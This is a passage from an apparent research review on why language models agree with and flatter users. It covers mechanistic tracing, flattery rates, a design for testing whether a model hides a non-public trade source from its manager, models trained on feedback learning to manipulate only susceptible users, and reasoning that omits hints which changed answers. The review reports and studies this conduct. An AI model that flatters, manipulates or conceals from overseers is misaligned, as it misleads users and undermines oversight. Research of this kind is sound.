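In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of a stated opinion through three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared science questions with and without an added sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", using only questions where the sentence made the model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

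A language model processes text in layers, each containing *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. Chen and colleagues ran the model on both prompts, one with the user's opinion and one without. They then replaced part of the model's internal activity in the first run with the matching activity from the second. If this restored the correct answer, that part had been carrying the user's influence.

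At around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The answer appeared only from layer 17. A small set of heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Replacing the activity of four of them reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option, which later heads use to retrieve the answer. Eight of the ten most important ones also mattered when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so they don't simply copy a letter. When Chen and colleagues moved the activity of these early heads into an unrelated question, the original wrong answer became only slightly more likely. Activity from the later heads had about five times the effect.

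"Are you sure?" casts doubt on the model's answer without offering another, and it works differently. Only four of the ten most important heads were the same, and several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A model can therefore abandon a correct answer through different processes. This result comes mainly from Llama, because Gemma-2-9B changed its answer so rarely under this kind of doubt that only 12 usable examples remained.

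None of these heads has been shown to represent approval, but finding heads that carry the user's opinion doesn't rule out a forecast of approval. A model would need to represent that the customer thinks the table is pine whether it treats her view as evidence or predicts that she would like to hear "pine", so removing the opinion would prevent agreement in both cases. To find a forecast, researchers would need to keep the opinion fixed and change how the user is likely to react, for instance by comparing a customer who hates being corrected with one who has asked to be corrected.

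Chen and colleagues also examined the version of Llama that had only been through pretraining. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in both versions, but the assistant's ten strongest early heads had less than half as much effect in the pretrained version. The heads that retrieve the answer barely differed. Pretraining thus seems to teach a model to use assertions in its prompt, and post-training to give them more influence. This combines the evidence explanation with the one based on habit. (The base model has no chat format, so the researchers used the bare assertion "The answer is (B)" in this comparison, and it did not test any response to a user as such.)

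### Flattery, comfort and concealment

Weighing evidence explains flattery less naturally than it explains factual agreement. The customer could send the shop a poem about her broken table without claiming that the poem is good, and the model might still call it wonderful.

*Sycophantic Praise* estimates how much praise a reply contains and how much the person's contribution deserves, and counts only the excess as flattery. The deserved amount depends on who is asking, so "Great job!" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but not an engineer who does the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised people too much in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, compared to 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of replies about moral reasoning. Models might flatter people more where praise is safer because nobody can prove it wrong. The difference might also arise because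 praise is more common in text about personal views than in answers to chemistry questions.

The pruning experiment suggests that flattery has a different basis from factual agreement. Shapira and colleagues found that removing the 1,000 weights had no consistent effect on excessively positive feedback or emotional validation. Averaged over three kinds of work, the rate of positive feedback rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. The audience result for factual questions may therefore not apply to flattery.

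A theory of politeness makes it clear what an audience test of flattery should look for. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, applied a mathematical description of how people choose tactful words. In their stories, someone has baked a cake and asks a friend for an opinion. The friend's choice of words depends on a weighted sum:

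value of a remark = a × how well it conveys the truth + b × how good it makes the listener feel + c × how well it shows the speaker's priorities

Suppose the cake deserves one star out of five. "Terrible" makes the listener certain of this, while "not amazing" leaves her thinking that one, two and three stars are equally likely. The theory measures truth by the logarithm of the probability she gives the right rating, which is 0 for "terrible" and about −1.1 for "not amazing". It measures feeling by the average number of stars she will infer, which is 1 for "terrible" and 2 for "not amazing". We leave out the last term for now. If truth and feeling have equal weight, "terrible" scores 1 and "not amazing" scores 0.9, so the friend is slightly more likely to say "terrible". If feeling has twice the weight of truth, the scores are 2 and 2.9, and the friend will probably say "not amazing".

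A speaker who chose words this way would be using forecast-guided selection, because each score depends on what the listener will conclude. The last term is closer to self-attribution, since it concerns what she will conclude *about the speaker*, for instance that he is trying to be kind. If she were never going to hear the remark, neither term would matter, and he could write "terrible" in his private notes.

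Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to choices by Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on truth relative to feeling. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same goals shifted people's weights. But as with the description fitted to GPT-5 in the inspection game, a good fit doesn't show that a model calculates the listener's reaction. A model could have learned from examples that people call bad cakes "not amazing". The study also didn't vary whether the listener would hear the remark.

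*Sycophantic Praise* also doesn't vary who will read the reply. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) comes slightly closer by presenting ambiguous social situations in the first or third person. Models adopted the narrator's side in 13 of 36 replies to first-person stories and 7 of 36 replies to third-person ones. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. The change in wording also changed whose story it was, but the same user would read the reply either way.

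Most praise addresses someone, so in a test of whether flattery depends on the audience, a model might drop "What a lovely poem you've written!" when only a grader will read the reply, just because the poet isn't there to be addressed. It would be better to have the model score the poem out of ten and write a short assessment in the third person, and to vary whether the poet or only an editor will see the results. If the score were higher when the poet would see it, that would be evidence of a response to the audience that conventions of address couldn't explain.

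*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes the design of an experiment with this structure for concealment. The model has to write a report while a manager, Amy, is looking into a trade that relied on a non-public source. Either Amy will read the report, or she has closed the matter and won't. She also has no independent record of where the trade came from, a partial record, or a complete one that names the source. The model rates how much its report could change what Amy concludes as "substantially", "somewhat" or "not".

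The design separates a general reluctance to admit wrongdoing from concealment that serves a purpose. A model that hides the source out of habit should do so in all six combinations. If it hides the source to mislead Amy, it should do so mostly when she will read the report and doesn't already know. The question about Amy's conclusions tests whether the model's forecasts follow the same pattern. Unlike the forecasts in the persuasion section, these concern the effect of a report that the prompt identifies as the model's own. The compliance archive would still complicate the comparison, because the report goes there even when Amy won't read it, and a model might hide the source from the archive's readers.

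### Training on approval

If sycophancy comes from a habit, training has to reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. It also found that people tended to give higher ratings to responses that agreed with them. *Preference models*, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to train assistants, tended to rate such responses higher too.

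A preference model predicts approval, much like the separate program that ranked replies in the persuasion trials. But the preference model's predictions affect the assistant only through training, so the assistant may learn a habit of agreeing without learning to predict approval.

More recent work suggests that human ratings favour agreement less than this history implies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined pairs of responses from three collections of human judgments. For each pair, they measured whether people had preferred the more agreeable response:

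| Collection | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people on Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, but those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Even a dataset in which agreement is mostly deserved could teach a model to agree with users whether or not they are right, and a small preference for agreement could grow over many rounds of training.

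Automated judges can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using scores from another model that judged its responses. When the judging instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the figure isn't an estimate for typical training.

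Training can also make a model treat some readers differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, only some of whom gave good ratings to manipulative replies. The models learned to identify these users and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

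This selective behavior looks more like predicting readers' reactions than blanket agreement does, but a model could learn it without predicting reactions as it writes. Training rewarded one kind of reply to messages with certain features and another kind to the rest. The model could simply learn that rule, much as the model in the letters example could learn to write warmly. To look for self-attribution, researchers could tell the trained model that a susceptible user will never see its reply. If the model follows a rule that depends only on the user's messages, it would still write a manipulative reply.

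In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

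The episode is good evidence that optimising for approval can make a model more eager to please, but it is compatible with all four explanations. Giving more weight to users' ratings could strengthen a habit of agreeing, increase the influence of users' claims, or teach the model to predict approval and aim for it.

### What models write about their reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the furniture shop's model wrote "she will be happier if I tell her it is pine", that would be more direct evidence of a forecast than anything in its final answer, and the word "I" would connect the forecast to the model's own reply. The experiments by Shapira and Chen asked for little more than an option letter, so they provide no such evidence.

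A model may be influenced by approval without mentioning it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. Some hints invited sycophancy, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

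These models had used information from the prompt without acknowledging it. A forecast of the reader's approval would be harder to spot, because it doesn't have to appear in the prompt. Written reasoning that mentions approval is more informative, but it could be a plausible explanation that had little influence on the answer. Researchers could test its influence by changing the sentence to "she will be happier if I tell her the truth" and seeing whether the model switches to "oak".

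### Whether users actually approve

The word "sycophancy" suggests a wish to gain someone's favour. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the common methods for studying sycophancy and finds that none of the studies explicitly measured how people perceive the replies. It recommends calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" unless researchers have measured human perception.

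*The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides a questionnaire for rating sycophancy in conversations. People using it gave higher scores to a chatbot designed to be highly sycophantic than to a less sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Sycophantic replies affected how they judged the conflict and what they intended to do about it.

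Asking readers which answer they would prefer could help distinguish models that agree out of habit from models that forecast approval. Suppose some customers have guessed that their tables are pine but would rather hear that they are oak, because oak is worth more. A model that habitually agrees will tell them "pine", whereas one that accurately forecasts their approval will tell them "oak". Researchers who didn't ask the customers what they wanted to hear would record the first model as more sycophantic, even though only the second gave the customers the answer they wanted.

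## Models that predict the reply to their own messages

In most of the experiments so far, a model either wrote a text or predicted how people would respond to one. A few recent studies have a single model do both, predicting the reply to a message it has just written. If models attribute readers' reactions to their own text, we would most expect to see it in these studies.

### Generating the user's next turn

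When a chat model finishes its answer, the software normally waits for the user. It can instead add the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model write the user's next message. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) used this method in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* to test for what they call *interaction awareness*, some grasp of what will follow the model's answer.

They tested 11 open-weight models: eight from the Qwen3.5 family (0.8 to 397 billion parameters), two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. The models first answered questions from five datasets. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and two versions of GPQA contain expert-level multiple-choice questions. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows precise instructions.

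Another model then judged whether each generated user turn was a *genuine follow-up*, meaning that it referred to, reacted to or built on something specific in the conversation. For example, GLM-4.7 wrote a short and a long cover letter, then generated a user turn complaining that the short one was too long. A turn didn't count if it repeated the question, continued the assistant's answer, consisted of planning notes or set a new task. Human raters agreed with the judge in 90.5% of the cases they checked.

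Shekkizhar and colleagues first used deterministic generation, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 41.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 96.8% for the largest, but no Qwen model wrote a genuine follow-up more than 1% of the time, and five of the eight never did. When the researchers instead had the models sample each token at random according to its probability, Qwen3.5-27B's follow-up rate rose from 0% to 22%. The model had therefore given follow-ups some probability, even though its most likely continuation was something else.

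They also ran two controls, again with deterministic generation. One cut off roughly the last quarter of the answer, which gives a user an obvious reason to write back. The results on GSM8K, in per cent, include these:

| Model | Correct answers | Genuine follow-ups | Follow-ups with sampling | Follow-ups to a cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
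| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3 | 1.0 | 15.2 | 55.0 |

The other control added a general question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of the answer. On IFBench, this raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7 changed 99% of its user turns, but its rate stayed almost the same. The largest Qwen model's rate fell from 7.7% to 4.7%.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the measure detects a real property, which is largely separate from the ability to solve the task and is present but hidden in some models.

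### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar role

A model could fail this test even if it accurately represented how users react. Developers usually train a model to produce only the assistant's turns, so it gets little training in writing the user's. If its training conversations mostly contain one question and one answer, it may also predict a new question after the user marker, regardless of what came before.

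The models seem to fail more because they confuse the user's role with other roles or tasks than because they know little about users. Across the five datasets, the Qwen models repeated an earlier turn, usually the original question, 78.5% of the time. The gpt-oss models mostly restated or checked the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes. A model that had taken on the user's role but knew little about people would more likely write a misjudged reply, such as thanking the assistant for a wrong answer.

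Shekkizhar and colleagues consider this explanation. They point out that the Qwen models share a chat format but have rates from 0% to 13.1%, and that format alone would not explain why changing the answer affects gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 so strongly. I don't think either point is decisive.

Models of different sizes can differ in how firmly they learn the same convention, and an answer that breaks off mid-sentence may be a weaker sign that the exchange is over. Shekkizhar and colleagues also acknowledge that they measure what a model writes, not everything it represents internally.

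Their training experiment supports the formatting explanation. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of collaborative conversation built from 200 maths problems. The model was trained to predict only the assistant's turns, yet its rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on IFBench and from 2% to 46% on the harder version of GPQA. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. A version trained with reinforcement learning kept its accuracy, but its follow-up rate reached only about 10% on both IFBench and the harder GPQA. The model more likely learned that conversations continue than how people react to science answers, which 200 maths problems are unlikely to have taught it.

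Researchers who use models to play users, usually to test assistants cheaply, have run into the same problem. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that models kept to the user's role better when the researchers swapped the user and assistant labels, so that the simulated user's messages appeared in the assistant's turns. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), assistants told to act as users slipped back into the assistant's role in 20–60% of conversations. Larger assistants were not reliably better, but models trained to write users' messages improved with size.

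In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B reflect on the same 720 conversations from the user's perspective and from the assistant's, and took the average difference in its internal activity. Adding this difference while the model wrote requests made them shorter and more casual. When it was added at one layer, the requests' rating for resembling real users' messages rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5, which was higher than when the prompt asked for a user-like message. The model evidently represents more about how users write than its output normally shows.

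But models do seem to lack some knowledge. Jeong and colleagues also asked them to predict when real users would abandon a conversation, using conversations that ended after eight turns. Qwen3.5-9B picked the right turn 4.4% of the time, and 5.9% at best with the added activity. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Asking the model directly is a simpler way to separate what it knows from the effect of the format. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) uses a plain instruction to predict the user's next message, without switching roles. If a model failed when writing in the user's turn but succeeded when asked about the same conversation, the failure would be due to the format.

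The judge's standard is also looser than the phrase "genuine follow-up" suggests. In one case that counted as genuine, gpt-oss-120b kept working out whether a molecule was chiral in the user's turn, using the format of its own private reasoning. This text builds on the answer, but it doesn't predict what a user would write.

The most important comparison for self-attribution is missing. Shekkizhar and colleagues used the models' own answers on the five benchmarks but used supplied answers on two collections of real conversations, HealthBench and Coval. Rates were much higher with supplied answers (19–48%), but the topics also differed, and a person had actually replied in those conversations. These figures therefore don't show whether it mattered who wrote the answer. To test that, researchers would need to pair each question in one set with the model's own answer and an equally good one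 from another model, then compare the predicted replies.

Even a difference in that comparison could come from style, since a model may continue its own phrasing more easily. The model also completes its answer before predicting the reply, so the prediction can't have influenced the answer.

### Drafting, predicting and revising

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the reply to its message before sending it. Their assistant, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, helps a user with maths, programming or writing. At each turn, it writes a short plan and chooses whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft the user saw.

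If the model chooses to draft, it writes a full answer that the user can't yet see. The software then opens a user turn labeled as a prediction, and the model writes the reply it expects. A fixed set of rules checks this predicted reply for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a question mark or the word "wrong". If there are any, the model writes a new draft with the old draft and the predicted reply in its context. It can revise up to three times, and the user sees only the last version.

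In the furniture shop, the model might draft a long apology, predict that the customer will ask when someone is coming for the table, and add a collection date before sending it.

Training has two parts. One rewards whole conversations for completing the task, with a small deduction for the user's time and effort. The other teaches the model to predict replies. For each draft, the loss is high when the model gave the user's actual reply a low probability:

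prediction loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens in the reply) × log(probability of the reply, given the conversation and the draft)

The user replies only to drafts that the assistant sends, so Zeng and colleagues need another way to get reactions to the discarded ones. They simulate the user with another language model, Qwen3-32B, which has private information about the user's goals. After each conversation, they show the discarded drafts to the simulated user and train the assistant on the simulated user's replies to both sent and discarded drafts.

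This brings the model closer to an interventional forecast. The model writes every draft without seeing the user's private information, so a draft's tone can't reflect hidden knowledge of the reader the way it did in the letters between friends and strangers. This is already true of the drafts it sends, but the discarded drafts add replies that wouldn't otherwise exist, from the same user at the same point in the conversation. If the simulated customer asks about collection after one draft and accepts another, the model can learn what adding the date changed.

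However, the replies to discarded drafts are an imperfect substitute. When the simulated user responds to a second or third discarded draft, its input also includes the earlier drafts and the assistant's predictions of its replies. A simulated customer might therefore echo a complaint that the assistant predicted, whereas a real customer would have seen only the letter.

### What the predictions contributed

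Zeng and colleagues compared their method with the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without the drafting loop, and with versions that kept the loop but left out part of the training. The maths score is the percentage of problems solved, the coding score is the percentage of tests that the program passed, and the writing score measures overlap with a reference document:

| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
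|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no loop | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no loop | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Loop, without training on replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Full method, without the deduction for effort | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |

The improvement in maths from 74.1% to 79.6% combines the effects of the loop and of learning to predict replies. With the loop in place, training on replies added 1.8 points, about the size of the standard error on each score. Without the deduction for effort, training on replies added 5.0 points (from 77.2% to 82.2%). It raised the average score in all six such comparisons across the three tasks, and together these are more persuasive than any single comparison. It also meant the user had to write 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing.

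The predictions became more accurate. Word overlap between predicted and actual replies, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 11.9 to 19.7 in maths, from 14.0 to 43.8 in coding and from 10.5 to 35.8 in writing. Reinforcement learning alone produced little or no improvement. Part of the gain in maths arose because the untrained model often failed to write a prediction. A separate judge that compared meaning instead of wording also favoured the full method, by 46.6 to 29.9 in maths. These scores cover only drafts that the model sent, so they don't measure how often it was right when it predicted a complaint and changed the draft.

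The simulated user may also have been unusually easy to predict. It is instructed to answer "ok" when a program appears to meet its needs, and a model could improve its score by learning such stock replies. In maths, the simulated user has the correct answer and objects if the assistant gets it wrong, so the model could predict objections by checking its own work rather than by reasoning about a person. The writing task, in which the user has private preferences about content and length, tests knowledge of the reader more directly. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

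### Whether the predictor needs to know whose draft it is

This is forecast-guided selection by the definition used here. The predicted reply determines whether the model sends a draft or writes another, and the same network produces both the draft and the prediction. In the persuasion trials, by contrast, a separate program ranked the replies. The link between prediction and choice is built into the software, so we don't have to infer it from behaviour.

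We can reasonably go further and call this self-attribution. The model predicts what will happen if it sends a draft while it can still change it, and it learns from what its drafts would have led to. Its instructions call the draft its own solution and the predicted reply "your own forecast". If a person drafted a letter, imagined the reader's annoyance and softened the wording, we would say they had considered the effect of their words.

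But the training doesn't reward the model for representing the draft as its own. The prediction loss would be the same if a clerk had written the draft, and a model that predicted readers' reactions to anyone's letter could achieve an equally low loss. Authorship would matter when the draft is revised in response to the predicted complaint, but the software handles that step by passing the complaint to the model and asking for a new version. The loop therefore resembles the component described earlier that handles only its own system's drafts and doesn't need to mark them as its own.

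One could test this by replacing the model's drafts with another model's. If the predictions were just as accurate and the revisions just as good, the predictor would work on anyone's drafts. If they were worse, that might still be because the model had trained only on drafts in its own style. To rule this out, the researchers would need drafts that imitate that style, and would have to vary separately whether the prompt attributes them to the model.

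### Agents that predict what their actions will bring about

Besides sending messages, an agent may search a database or change a booking. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict what follows each of its actions, either a tool's output or a simulated customer's reply. The model receives a reward of one if its prediction is close enough in meaning to what happened, and zero otherwise.

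On a customer-service benchmark, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 31.9% to 38.8%, although the training never rewarded it for completing a task. Rewarding only the correct format gave 32.2%. The model doesn't have to write out predictions when it later acts, so what it learned about consequences seems to have carried over into its choices. But much of what it learned may concern software rather than people, since the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

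Learning to predict can improve an agent's behaviour even when the predictions aren't about the effects of that behaviour, so better performance doesn't by itself show that an agent is weighing consequences. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* trains agents to predict their own next several actions in successful attempts, but not the environment's responses in between. In three simulated environments, these agents did better overall than agents trained to predict the responses.

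### Debaters that expect to win

A debater that estimates its chance of winning is partly predicting how a judge will respond to its own speeches. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) staged 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it privately estimated its chance of winning.

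Only one side can win a debate, so well-calibrated estimates of the chance of winning would average 50% across the two sides. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finally put their chances at 75% or more. When models debated identical copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt stated that the chance was exactly 50%, the average estimate rose from 50% to 57.1%. College debaters were also overconfident in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, putting their chances at 65% on average.

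Each model's error favoured its own side, so the models must have kept track of which side was theirs. But the prompt assigned them a side, so they didn't have to recognise their own speeches to know it. The order of events may also have contributed to the error. Each model gave its estimate after writing its latest speech but before reading the opponent's speech for that round, so it always had one more speech for its own side than against it.

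The same model could read the finished debate as an outsider and estimate each side's chances. If its estimates were close to 50%, the overconfidence would probably come from taking part. Researchers could test whether authorship also matters by having a model defend a side using speeches another model wrote. If it became just as confident, it would be favouring its own side regardless of who wrote the speeches.

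## Whether models can tell their own text from that of others

In the debates, the prompt identified each model's side. Without this information, a model can attribute a reader's reaction to its own text only if it has some other way of treating the text as its own.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that recognising one's own output is a prerequisite for owning it, and that owning it is a prerequisite for accountability. This is too strong, because a shopkeeper who has forgotten writing a letter can still accept that he wrote it if he sees his signature on the shop's copy. But he does need some reason to connect the letter with himself.

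### Style, labels and intentions

A model could recognize its own text by style. If it tends to open apologies by telling customers that they are right to be annoyed, it might be able to pick out its own letter from among others. This would work even if someone pasted the letter into a new conversation, but a clerk who had read hundreds of the model's letters could do the same.

A model could also use the role label and treat everything in the assistant's turn as its own. The label identifies one letter in one conversation, which style can't do because other copies of the same model may be writing similar letters for other shops. But the label can be wrong, as it is when someone else writes the start of the assistant's turn (a prefill).

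Or the model could have access to what it intended to write. While generating a letter, it computes which words are likely to come next, and later steps can draw on those earlier computations. Suppose the clerk replaces one of the model's sentences with another in the same style and leaves the letter in the assistant's turn. Neither style nor label would reveal the change, but a comparison with what the model had been about to write might. (The evidence on whether networks make such comparisons comes mainly from prefill experiments and measurements of internal activity.)

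Most behavioural tests show the model a text outside the conversation that produced it. This removes the label showing who wrote the text, and most of any access the model might have had to the intentions behind it, so these tests mainly measure whether a model can recognise its own style.

### Asking models which text is theirs

Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about whether models can recognise their own text. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, without any training for the task. When they trained models to get better at this, the models also favoured their own summaries more. Davidson and colleagues, however, found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. They suggested that models which seemed to succeed were choosing the answer they judged best.

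Bai and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, among them stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts and, for each one, answered whether it had written the text and which of the ten models had.

Only a tenth of the texts were a model's own, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, although longer texts should contain more clues. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never classified a text as their own, while GLM classified nearly half of them as its own.

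When the models had to name the author of a text, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these two families. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of a phrase beginning "not merely", but Gemini had written the text and used "not merely" the most of the ten models.

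Some of these failures may have little to do with recognising text. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. In another, it dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name, saying that no such model had been released. When the researchers asked GLM who it was, it identified itself as Claude half the time. A model could recognise its own style and still give the wrong answer because it is cautious or misidentifies itself. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to recognise themselves.

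Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, used a score that corrects for caution. They had five models write solutions to programming problems, then showed each model one solution at a time and asked whether it was the author:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of its own solutions that it claims + share of others' solutions that it disowns)

A model that labels 80% of solutions as its own, regardless of who wrote them, would have a balanced accuracy of ½ × (80% + 20%) = 50%, as would a model that never labels any as its own. Across five models and three sets of problems, balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%.

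In a second task, each model saw its own solution next to another model's and had to pick its own. Here some models did much better than chance and others much worse. The results, in per cent, include these:

| Model choosing | Author of the other solution | Pairs in which its own solution was longer | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97 | 81.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 83.9 |
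| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6 | 30.5 |

Claude Haiku looks good at recognising its own solutions when they are paired with DeepSeek's, but bad at it when they are paired with GPT-5's. Across all 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Most of the models seem to have claimed whichever solution was longer and better documented. Always picking the longer solution would have been correct on 97.5% of GPT-5's pairs with Grok, which is better than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 seems to have relied more on documentation, since it showed no preference for the longer solution when the other model's code was also documented.

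Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and other documentation from the code and gave the variables neutral names. Of the twelve results they retested, ten fell to between 44% and 58%, and the other two followed a remaining difference in length. A simple classifier trained to tell the authors apart still performed well above chance on most pairs, so the code contained traces of its author that the models didn't use when asked.

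Telling two styles apart is also different from knowing whose they are. In another task, a model had to decide which of two solutions a named model had written. For two pairs of authors, every model that tried did worse than chance, because it could distinguish the styles but attached the wrong names to them. (An early version of this task listed the names in the same order as the solutions, and most models scored 86–99% from that clue alone.)

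The self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests an easier distinction. A model continues a passage from its first 128 characters, and the researchers pair this continuation with the human original. They label the two writers "Entity 1" and "Entity 2" and ask the model which one it is. In a second version, the model sees another pair of texts and must match each text to an entity. Random guessing would be right half the time in both versions.

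Li and colleagues compare the task to knowing that you, rather than Van Gogh, painted a picture, even if you no longer remember painting it. But the alternative author is always human, so a model could pass the first version by recognising machine-written text in general and knowing that it is a machine. The second version requires no self-knowledge, since an outsider who had seen the first pair could match the second. Nearly all of the 18 models scored above chance across the abilities in the benchmark, but a good score on this task wouldn't show that a model can tell its own text from another model's.

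### Recognising oneself as one recognises others

The newest models are much better at identifying authors, at least of prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. On texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 97.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol managed only 58.8%.)

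Models can also recognise text written by others. To reach 97.5%, Argon must have recognised texts from Anthropic and OpenAI almost as reliably as Google's. Fable 5.2 identified the human author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. When the models explained their answers, they mentioned features that any attentive reader could notice, such as dry wit and spaced dashes in Claude's texts, or stacked adjectives and clichés in Gemini's.

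Opus may therefore attribute a text to Claude in the same way that Argon attributes it. To conclude that the text might be its own, Opus only needs to add that it is a Claude model.

Desai and colleagues found that a model's accuracy in identifying a text's author depends on how much of that author's writing it has probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 named the exact model behind 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but behind only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The models usually named an older model from the same company instead. A new model therefore has difficulty recognising its own style, because its pretraining data predates anything it wrote. Post-training on its own answers might help, but otherwise it has to rely on its resemblance to older models from the same company.

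If a model had a private way of recognising its own text, we would expect it to identify that text better than an equally capable model could. Researchers could test this by comparing how well Opus and Argon identify stories by Opus. Desai and colleagues report a small related result from a test in which Opus and Sol judged whether people or AI had written various stories, including some of their own. Both models gave Sol's stories higher scores than Opus's, and the researchers conclude that recognising one's own writing had minimal effect.

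Recognising a text by its style gives a model third-person knowledge, like Perry's belief that some shopper in the supermarket had a torn sack. A model can work out that Claude wrote a letter without realising that it is itself Claude, and a model with GLM's confusion might take Claude's letters for its own. Even a model that correctly identifies a letter as Claude's has learned only what kind of writer produced it, because another copy of Claude may have sent the letter to another customer.

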